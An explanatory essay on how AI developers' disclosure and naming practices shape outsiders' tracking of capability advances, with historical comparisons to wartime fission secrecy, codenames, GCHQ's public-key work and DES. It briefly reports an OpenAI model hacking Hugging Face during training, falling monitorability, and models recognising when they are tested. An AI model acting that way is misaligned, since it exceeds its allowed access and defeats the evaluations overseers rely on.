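# How AI developers' disclosure practices affect outside tracking of capability advances

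## What do AI developers choose to disclose, and who tries to track them?

Frontier AI models, those among the most capable at a given time, come from a fairly small group of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These developers train and test their models in private, and their own staff often use a model before anyone else can. A capability advance (an increase in what the best existing model can do) therefore tends to be hidden at first from outsiders, including researchers, evaluators, journalists, governments, rival companies and the public. They learn of it afterwards from an announcement, a technical document, a leak, or their own tests once they have access.

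Developers largely determine how much outsiders learn about a model and how late they learn it. They decide what to call the model, when to mention it, which results to publish and which outsiders get access.

### From training run to public release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes how developers usually build and deploy a model. They collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs, and alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied. They then connect it to other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, and deploy it. They may deploy it only to their own employees.

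While training a model, a developer may reveal that it exists, perhaps under a codename (the name staff use before there is a public one), along with its size, the amount of computation used, or any incidents during training. These disclosures can be patchy. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told the public that it had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its AI hacked the platform Hugging Face. OpenAI used the pause to tighten isolation, network controls and monitoring. But according to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size or parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the network), so outsiders can only guess how large it is.

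Internal testing and staff use come next. An internal model is one that employees can use but outsiders cannot yet. The developer may publish its test scores, describe how staff work with it, or disclose nothing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark results and a leap in hacking ability for its Mythos model before releasing it. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos had been "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". In 2025, OpenAI similarly reported that an unreleased experimental model had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

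A limited preview gives some outsiders, such as evaluators or customers, access to a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 before its release. GPT-6 Astra went first to "a limited set of organizations" and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and software developers, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Some models are never released beyond a limited preview, and others are not previewed at all. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 publicly, which made independent evaluation impossible, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI.

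Developers disclose the most at general release, though they still choose what to include. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gave customers the release name, the prices ($8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, a token being a small unit of text), and several favourable test scores, some from OpenAI's own internal benchmark. It also reported that many OpenAI employees use the companion model, Sol, by default. The headline comparison put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but the two scores were not quite comparable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a substitute model had stepped in.

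Developers usually publish a system card alongside such an announcement, reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reviews the card for this release. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement. It had never before deployed a model externally with a "High" rating for self-improvement. OpenAI also reported that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had conceded that the model's "monitorability" had fallen, which roughly means that overseers found it harder to infer its intentions from its reasoning and actions. Such admissions do little to help sales, which is a reason to give system cards more weight than launch posts, even though the same company writes both.

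### Disclosure lag and release lag

Two intervals matter for anyone reconstructing this history. The disclosure lag runs from when a capability first exists inside a developer to when the developer tells outsiders about it. The release lag starts at the same point and ends when outsiders can use the capability.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's new model first solves a class of programming problems that no earlier model could solve on 15 January 2027. The developer announces the model on 15 April and releases it on 15 July, so the disclosure lag is three months and the release lag is six. Until the announcement, outsiders wrongly believe that no model can solve these problems, and they have no way of noticing the error. They then cannot test the developer's claim until the model is released in July.

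Suppose a chart of AI progress places each model at its release date, which is the date outsiders can most easily find. An advance made in January but released in July would appear in July. The chart can also get the order of events wrong. If a rival reached the same capability on 15 March and released its model on 15 May, it would appear to be two months ahead when it was actually two months behind.

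In practice, the starting date is hard to determine, even for the developer. Developers keep refining a model after it first shows a new skill, so they may spend part of a six-month release lag improving it, and the July model may be better than the January one. A model can also have a capability before its developers discover it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which means the developer's own pre-release tests could miss a dangerous capability.

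### What different outsiders need to know

To estimate the trend in AI capabilities, forecasters need comparable scores and accurate dates for many models from many companies. An unreported strong model distorts their estimates more than an unreported weak one.

Regulators care more about risk, and an internal model matters to them from the day staff start using it. Charnock and colleagues list questions a developer could answer about such a model: how long it works without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, who has access, and how the company has tried to break its own safeguards. Policymakers who act early may impose ineffective rules, while those who wait for firm evidence leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", and a long disclosure lag extends the wait for evidence.

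The figures that help outside forecasters often help a developer's competitors too. Charnock and colleagues concede that details of model families, or of how a company divides its computing power, could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before release. A visible shift of computing power towards internal research might also push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving summaries to the public and details to regulators or auditors. They also propose that developers report benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If developers complied, the disclosure lag for the capabilities those benchmarks measure would fall to about three months at most. But scores that go only to a regulator would not help outside forecasters, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are hard to run reliably and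 that the best models may already score close to the maximum.

Journalists and the public want to know what an advance means. At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day see the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI able to learn and reason as humans do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported his suggestion alongside a warning from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind one of the tests on which Astra excelled, that a near-perfect score on its puzzles did not prove general intelligence. Astra's score also fell from 99.9% to 62.7% when it ran on neutral software, and few newspaper readers could have worked out either point from the launch.

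### The measures outsiders use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are easy to compare, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. After that, the best models all score near the top and the test no longer shows which is better.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, but for years it was a good one because most gains came from bigger training runs. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so outsiders can infer less from training compute alone than they once could.

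A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The evaluation nonprofit METR publishes the best-known series of time-horizon estimates.

To compare models across many years and tests, Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 link them, and with enough links of this kind one can estimate how hard every test is and how able every model is, all on one scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

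1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can still behave quite differently. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, about 13 points are enough.

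Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a range of plausible values. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, mostly older tests, Epoch relies on developer-reported scores. Google DeepMind also funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers helped write it. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses this, adds that Epoch holds full rights over the index, and points to the public code, which anyone can use to rerun the calculation.

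Two other weaknesses of the ECI matter more. A single number hides what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" performance, excellent on some hard tasks and poor on some easy ones. A model also needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, so an internal model with no published scores is missing from the index.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before then and about 15 after, though Epoch AI warned that its figures for models from before 2023 were highly uncertain. The two analyses give similar estimates of the recent pace, although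 they differ somewhat on the earlier period.

A model's release date does not affect its score, but it determines where the model sits on the trend line. At 14 points a year, the six-month lag in the invented case amounts to 7 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 (150, released in August 2025) and GPT-5.3 Codex (156, released in February 2026). A developer that held a model back for half a year could therefore leave the public's picture of the frontier off by about the width of the 90% interval that Epoch gives for Claude Fable 5 (159 to 166).

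A release lag distorts the slope of the line only when the lag changes. If every model came out six months late, the line would run six months behind and still rise at the right rate. But if the lag grows from nothing to six months over two years while true progress holds steady at 14 points a year, the models released in those two years contain only eighteen months of progress. The line then climbs 21 points instead of 28, and readers see a slowdown that didn't happen. If the lag instead shrinks from six months to nothing over those two years, the line climbs 35 points and readers see a false acceleration.

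The speed-up of 2024 looks real, and shrinking release lags probably do not explain it. For a true gain of 8 points a year to appear as 15 for two years, developers would have had to cut about 21 months from their release lag in that time, which means they would have been withholding their best models for nearly two years beforehand. It is much less certain where the frontier stands on any given day.

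Correcting for the lags would require dates for internal models, and the public record of these is thin. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, particularly those used only inside the companies. They note that some developers are highly transparent and accept that trade secrets justify withholding some information. Their evidence stops at December 2025, and developers have disclosed somewhat more since. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a section on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reduced it to two facts, that OpenAI's staff had been using the models and that the controls on them resembled those for customers.

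## What did secrecy and naming hide in earlier technologies?

Outsiders can rarely check their guesses about an AI developer's unreleased models, because the developer's records stay closed. Archives have opened on four older cases, nuclear fission, wartime weapons and two episodes in cryptography, so one can compare what outsiders inferred with what insiders had. The fifth case, the chip industry, involved little secrecy, but a term that began as a measurement gradually became a brand name.

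### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it in two, a process called fission. If each fission frees enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the resulting chain reaction sustains itself and could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been looking for one since 1933. He heard about fission in New York in January 1939 and began trying to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it.

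The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs the campaign from the participants' papers and from interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a strong team in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to free neutrons. He also promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence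 in *Nature* that fission does free neutrons.

Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released. By mid-March Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had estimated about two (the true value is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay publishing them. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who discovered what and when, but journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results in manuscript. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a competing team in Washington promised to cooperate.

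Joliot refused to join the secrecy pact. According to Weart, he believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. The team also needed credit for discoveries to win money for nuclear power. They thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington team had made the same discovery first. The Washington team had seen a different kind of neutron, which emerges some seconds after fission.

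In April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One physicist warned the British government, and others wrote to two German ministries. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted letters to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. One team's refusal had been enough to end the attempt at secrecy, and its paper led to state-backed research in at least two countries.

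Self-censorship succeeded a year later, as France was falling. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, became chairman of a uranium subcommittee at the National Research Council and, on his own initiative, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee let the innocuous ones through and withheld the rest, though a limited number of researchers could read them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks he had imposed total censorship on American fission research without government involvement.

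The most valuable result the American physicists withheld may have been Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson's measurement showing that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that most reactor designs need to slow neutrons down while absorbing very few of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret when a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him to. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart suggests, cautiously, that publication might have changed the course of the war. Because of the secrecy, French physicists who had escaped to England, and later the British, also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

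Breit's screening began slightly too late to keep one important clue out of print. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in producing plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. Only weeks before, Szilard had persuaded a Princeton physicist to withhold a paper predicting the whole sequence.

Anyone who followed the journals could see that publication had stopped. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. According to Scientific Russia's short biographical note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw recent foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume research and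 build a bomb. The bookseller and blogger Ptak repeats a related story, that the lack of any American response to the Soviet discovery of spontaneous fission helped convince Soviet physicists of the same thing. But Ptak adds that Americans may not have wished to reply because Stalin had signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in August 1939.

Flyorov was right about the weapons because he was reading in 1942, when the United States and Britain did have a bomb programme. A reader who drew the same conclusion about the United States from the same gap in the autumn of 1940 would have been premature, because the physicists had started censoring themselves while their government was still doing little. The gap also gave Flyorov no technical details, such as that carbon works as a moderator or that plutonium makes a bomb.

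It is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter mattered. According to an archive's summary of a later letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, Stalin decided to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 because of intelligence reports and prodding from his own scientists. Scientific Russia likewise reports that the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, when intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

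The United States deliberately ended part of the secrecy in August 1945, when the US Army released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a technical history by the physicist Henry Smyth, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, wrote in the foreword that it held all the scientific information the Army could release, and he warned of penalties for anyone who disclosed more. The book therefore informed the public and also showed project scientists what they could discuss. Its outline of the events of 1939 is sound, but it says little about motives. Smyth wrote that Joliot's refusal was "apparently" due to one letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Readers learned the French team's other reasons only later, from historians like Weart.

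### Wartime codenames

A good codename lets insiders refer to a project without revealing what it is. Britain called its atomic bomb work "Tube Alloys", which suggests routine metallurgy and would have given an outsider who saw only the name no reason to think of a bomb. The US State Department's *List of papers* for a wartime conference in Washington shows Winston Churchill and President Roosevelt's assistant, Harry Hopkins, using the name in 1943 as they argued over how much atomic research their countries should share.

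The safest way to choose code names is at random, so that they have no connection with what they stand for. *The Art of Naming Operations* (Sieminski, 1995) describes how American officers went through a dictionary in early 1942 and listed 10,000 common nouns and adjectives that did not suggest military activities or places. But leaders on both sides liked to name major operations themselves. Hitler named the invasion of the Soviet Union "Barbarossa", after an emperor who had extended German authority over the Slavs. Nobody acted on that hint, but British intelligence guessed the target of "Sealion", his plan to invade Britain, from its name. The Allies renamed their planned landing in southern France from "Anvil" to "Dragoon" because they feared the enemy would work out what "Anvil" meant.

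Churchill set out rules for choosing codenames in a 1943 note to General Hastings Ismay, after crossing out many unsuitable names on a list. MuckRock's *Winston Churchill’s simple rules for naming your covert operation* traces a copy to the CIA, where the deputy director circulated it in 1952. Churchill ruled out names that were boastful, gloomy or frivolous, ordinary words in common use, and the names of living people. He also wanted names that did not suggest the character of the operation, but most of his rules had little to do with secrecy. He did not want a mother to have to say that her son had died in an operation called "Bunnyhug". He recommended names from classical heroes, Greek and Roman myths, constellations and famous racehorses.

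Mythology is a risky source of code names because mythical figures have well-known attributes. German engineers called one of their bomber-navigation systems "Wotan", after the one-eyed chief god of Germanic myth. R. V. Jones, a physicist assigned to scientific intelligence by the British Air Staff, took the single eye as a hint that the system used a single radio beam.

Jones already knew of systems with crossing beams. The CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* reprints a 1947 lecture in which he recounts how he found the first, "Knickebein", in June 1940. The bombers dropped their bombs where the beams met, in an area little more than half a mile wide over London. The Germans had disguised the receivers in their aircraft as equipment for landing in poor visibility. A leading British authority on radio waves insisted that no such beam could bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over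 England, and his objection nearly stopped a test flight to look for the beams. On 21 June the aircraft found them on the expected frequencies and in the expected place.

The system Jones linked with Wotan, or the "Y Apparatus", did use one beam. A bomber flew along the beam while operators measured its distance from the transmitter, and it dropped its bombs when it reached the right distance. The British had worked out how the system operated months in advance, and they jammed it the first time the Germans relied on it to mark targets.

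In the lecture, Jones credited "one or two lucky guesses" and the Oslo report, an anonymous account of German weapons that had reached the British in November 1939. The report described German experiments with that method of measuring range but didn't mention beams, so it supported only half of his solution. His reading of the name was much weaker evidence, because documents that came to light later showed that the Germans had called the earlier X Apparatus, which used crossing beams, "Wotan I" and the Y Apparatus "Wotan II".

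Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the problem plain:

odds of a single beam after learning the name = odds before × P(name | single beam) / P(name | crossing beams)

Jones thought the Germans were much more likely to name a system after the one-eyed god Wotan if it used a single beam. But they had given the name to both single-beam and multi-beam systems, so it was weak evidence and should hardly have changed his mind. His conclusion was correct, but he reached it partly by luck.

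Wording also misled British intelligence in September 1939, when a speech by Hitler caused alarm about a secret weapon. According to Jones, a translator had mistaken a reference to the whole air force for a reference to one specific weapon.

After World War II, according to Sieminski, the US War Department created a new category of unclassified "nicknames" for administration, morale and public information. Admiral William Blandy chose "Crossroads" for the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, and told a Senate committee that seapower, airpower and perhaps humanity itself were at a crossroads. Such a name gives reporters an interpretation of an event before its results are known.

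### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver safely. In 1970 James Ellis, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed that they could communicate securely without sharing a key first. Ellis was inspired by a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998). In that scheme, the receiver of a call adds noise to the line so that eavesdroppers cannot hear the speaker. The receiver knows the noise and can subtract it, so the speaker needs no secret.

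Ellis had the principle but no practical mathematical method for carrying it out. His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson supplied another around 1974. Williamson's closely resembles what cryptographers now call Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Two people agree openly on a prime number p and a base g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and again takes the remainder after dividing by p. Both get the remainder for g^(ab), which becomes their shared key.

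If p = 23 and g = 5, and the two people choose the secrets 6 and 15, they send each other 8 and 19 and both calculate the key 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error, but with primes hundreds of digits long, no practical method is known for ordinary computers.

GCHQ kept all of this to itself. Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists try to be the first to publish because their work gains value by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Americans who knew nothing of the British work, published the idea in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon followed with RSA, which was essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ had never published on the subject, so outsiders could not notice that papers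 had stopped appearing, and they credited the Americans with the discovery.

GCHQ acknowledged the earlier work in December 1997, shortly after Ellis's death. The claim rests mostly on the agency's own documents, so some caution is warranted. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* describes a series of six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. His acceptance lends the claim considerable support because he had more to lose from it than almost anyone. The mathematics site The Aperiodical reports that GCHQ later also published two of Ellis's papers from 1970.

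The disclosure lag, from Ellis's idea to GCHQ's announcement, was about 27 years, but outsiders lacked the idea for only about six. They lacked the two practical methods for even less time, about four years for Cocks's and two for Williamson's. For two decades, outsiders were wrong about who had invented public-key cryptography and when, but they knew it was possible. GCHQ also made little use of its head start. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that the agency was only then considering applications, and that many colleagues worried about impostors feeding false messages into the system. The invention became the basis of everyday internet security through the outsiders' public work, as the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* recounts.

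### The DES cipher

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the data sent between its cash machines and its computers. IBM's cipher became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. The government published the complete algorithm, but after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM did not publish the reasons for the algorithm's design.

The unexplained part was a set of eight tables, the S-boxes, each of which turns six bits (ones or zeros) into four. Without them, the cipher would be a simple linear calculation that anyone could undo. Coppersmith (1994) recalls in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that many people suspected the silence concealed a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let those who knew of it read the messages. They were right that IBM was hiding something important, but it was a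 strength of the cipher.

IBM's designers had known since 1974 of a powerful attack, which outsiders later named differential cryptanalysis. The attacker does not follow one message through the cipher, since the unknown key scrambles it at every stage. Instead the attacker encrypts two messages that differ in chosen places and follows the difference. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Before each S-box the cipher combines the messages a and b with the same key bits k, and

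(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

so the key disappears from the difference. If an S-box turns some input difference into one particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict the likely path of the difference through the cipher, and use pairs that follow it to work out the key.

The designers chose the S-boxes to make this very hard. Each input difference has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the designers allowed no more than eight of these to produce the same output difference. An attacker's guess therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of being right at each S-box the difference reaches. The designers also arranged the wiring between stages so that differences would spread to an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per stage. Over 12 stages, the difference reaches about 19 S-boxes, and the attacker's chance falls to about (1/4)^19, or roughly one in 300 billion.

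Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. Even their best attack on DES required the machine under attack to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. Cryptographers could now test the S-boxes against the method, and they found them far more resistant than random tables. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, this strongly suggested that IBM had known of the method in the 1970s. Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, confirmed it in 1994 and listed the design rules. He said that publishing them earlier would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and that the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Another copy of *Data Encryption Standard* quotes his colleague Walter Tuchman as saying that IBM numbered the documents and locked them in safes at the NSA's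 request.

Coppersmith had an interest in clearing his own design, but the tables had been public since 1977, and anyone could check them against his rules. He did not settle critics' other complaint, that DES's 56-bit key was too short. They were right, since by the late 1990s a purpose-built machine could try all the keys in days.

### Chip generations measured in nanometres

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing technology after a length. Until the 1990s the number roughly matched a real dimension, such as the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. Each new number was about 0.7 times the last, as in 45, 32 and 22 nanometres. A transistor with sides 0.7 times as long takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so each new name meant about twice as many transistors in the same space.

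Later, chip manufacturers kept using smaller nanometre figures to name each new technology, while the real dimensions shrank at different rates and transistors changed shape. The names came to mean "the next generation" rather than a length. In Intel's 10-nanometre technology, for example, neighbouring gates sat 54 nanometres apart. Each company also chose its own numbers. Intel's 10-nanometre technology packed about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly as many as its rival TSMC's 7-nanometre technology.

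Buyers and investors who compared the numbers concluded that Intel was a generation behind. They were wrong about density for that pair, but they had a point about timing, because Intel had brought its 10-nanometre chips to market years late, and by 2020 TSMC had moved on to another generation. In July 2021 Intel renamed its processes, which brought its numbers closer to its rivals' without changing the transistors. An improved version of its 10-nanometre process became "Intel 7", and the planned 7-nanometre process became "Intel 4". Intel acknowledged that the industry's names had stopped matching gate length in 1997.

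Specialists could find this out without the announcement, by reading the dimensions in engineering papers or by cutting a chip open and measuring it under an electron microscope. The public had only the names, which looked like measurements because they were in nanometres.

### What carries over to AI

GCHQ could keep a discovery to itself for 27 years because it had no customers to win and could prosecute employees who talked. AI developers make money by letting people use their models, so they have much less reason to hide a capability for that long. But they can sell access to a model while keeping its training methods secret, much as IBM sold a working cipher, DES, and kept the reasoning behind its design secret. Anyone could study the published DES tables for as long as they liked, whereas outsiders who can only send questions to a model can test what it does but have much less chance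 of discovering why.

IBM's arrangement with the NSA also makes it harder to separate corporate secrecy from state secrecy. If a government asked an AI developer to keep a method secret for security reasons, commercial pressure to publish might have little effect, and outsiders could wait decades for an explanation.

Rival developers would find it hard to agree to keep a large advance secret. Joliot published partly because he expected others to publish if he did not, and AI developers also fear losing credit and investment to a competitor. Without a war or a law to keep them in agreement, a joint attempt at secrecy would probably fail as soon as one developer refused. A single developer can still conceal its own work for some months, since it doesn't need anyone else to agree.

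Flyorov's inference would be harder to make about AI. He knew what physicists normally published, and he noticed that papers on a whole subject had stopped appearing. AI developers often withhold technical details for commercial reasons, whether or not they have made an advance, so one more missing paper is weak evidence. A sudden stop by a developer that had published steadily on some problem would be stronger evidence. Even then, an outsider would know only that something had changed, and the cause could simply be a new policy or the departure of the researchers.

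Physical evidence is also scarcer for AI. In 1940 Jones could send up an aircraft to look for a radio beam, and engineers can put a chip under a microscope, but a trained AI model is a file of numbers on a developer's computers. Outsiders can sometimes observe the large data centres and heavy electricity use that training requires. From these they can estimate the scale of the effort, but not how capable the model is.

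Under Szilard's and Breit's schemes, a journal or committee recorded the date of a paper withheld from the public, so that its author could claim the discovery later. AI developers could similarly lodge dated test results with an auditor or regulator. The public would not learn of an advance any sooner, but forecasters could eventually date it correctly without having to trust a claim the developer made years after the event.

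## What do project codenames tell outsiders?

Developers use internal codenames for frontier models because the models have no public name for most of their development. OpenAI's staff called GPT-5.5 "Spud". An outsider who overheard that name would have learned nothing about the model. Britain called its Second World War nuclear weapons programme "Tube Alloys" so that the name would be similarly uninformative.

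Codenames probably serve coordination more than secrecy. A large model affects many teams' plans at once, and the teams need a label for it that stays the same while those plans change. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, on a memo Altman sent to staff in March 2026. OpenAI had reportedly finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud and was closing its video app, Sora, to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities. Spud might also underpin a planned desktop app combining ChatGPT with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and its browser.

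A codename also lets a developer wait for test results before choosing a model's public name. Many people expected OpenAI's "Orion" to become GPT-5, but OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5. Anthropic seems to have been undecided about the name of its Mythos model until shortly before announcing it. Draft posts that it accidentally exposed in March 2026 used both "Mythos" and "Capybara" for what appeared to be the same model, according to Fortune.

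### How the names get out

Reporters obtain memos and other internal documents, as The Information did with Spud. These leaks tend to be the most informative because a memo describes a project as well as naming it. But they depend on one reporter's source, and follow-up articles usually add no new evidence.

Other names come out through public code, because developers prepare their websites and apps before a launch and can leave in a label for an unreleased model. On 1 November 2026, an account that follows AI posted a screenshot of the source code of Anthropic's Mythos page. According to Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, the code contained a hidden label, "Mythos 5.5", while the visible text still showed version 5.1. The label was gone by the next day.

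Model lists and usage statistics can also reveal names. LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programmers to many companies' models, automatically added an entry for "claude-fable-5-5" on 13 October after detecting the name in the catalogue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The entry soon disappeared because nothing from Azure confirmed it. Then some Codex users found "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage statistics, although the menu offered them only GPT-6 Astra. The new label made up 19.8% of one account's requests for the week. TestingCatalog, an outlet that tracks unreleased features, favours the explanation that OpenAI might be sending some customers' requests to the new model without telling them, to see how it compared (ITHome, *OpenAI 下一代 GPT-6.2 Astra 正灰度测试，Codex 用量统计中已单独列出*, 2026).

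Developers sometimes test a model publicly under an invented name, on a comparison site or a shared service, to collect reactions before their reputation is at stake. In September 2025 a model called "Sonoma Sky Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Inc. Russia reported that it could take in two million tokens at once, double the previous record, and that the blogger Wes Roth suspected it was a new version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Later that month xAI released Grok 4 Fast, which had the same two-million-token limit. Roth was probably right about the maker, but Inc. Russia had speculated about a new flagship that would put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whereas Grok 4 Fast was a cheap, quick model.

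Staff also hint at codenamed projects. In August 2024, after the press had reported on an OpenAI project called "Strawberry", Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in a garden.

A small group of accounts on X collects all this. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*, from August 2026, describes how a claim typically spreads. A leaker known as "leo", whom Axios calls reliable, posts it to more than 34,000 followers. "Chubby", an account run by Kim Isenberg, passes it on to more than 130,000. An investor or a chief executive adds a theory, and other accounts discuss both. TestingCatalog and Tibor Blaho, who takes apps apart to inspect their code, work closer to the original evidence.

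When many outlets repeat a claim, one screenshot can look like a dozen confirmations. ITHome and Kiến Thức, which publish in different countries, both cite the 19.8% figure, but they almost certainly took it from the same image. Readers should count the original observations, not the accounts repeating them.

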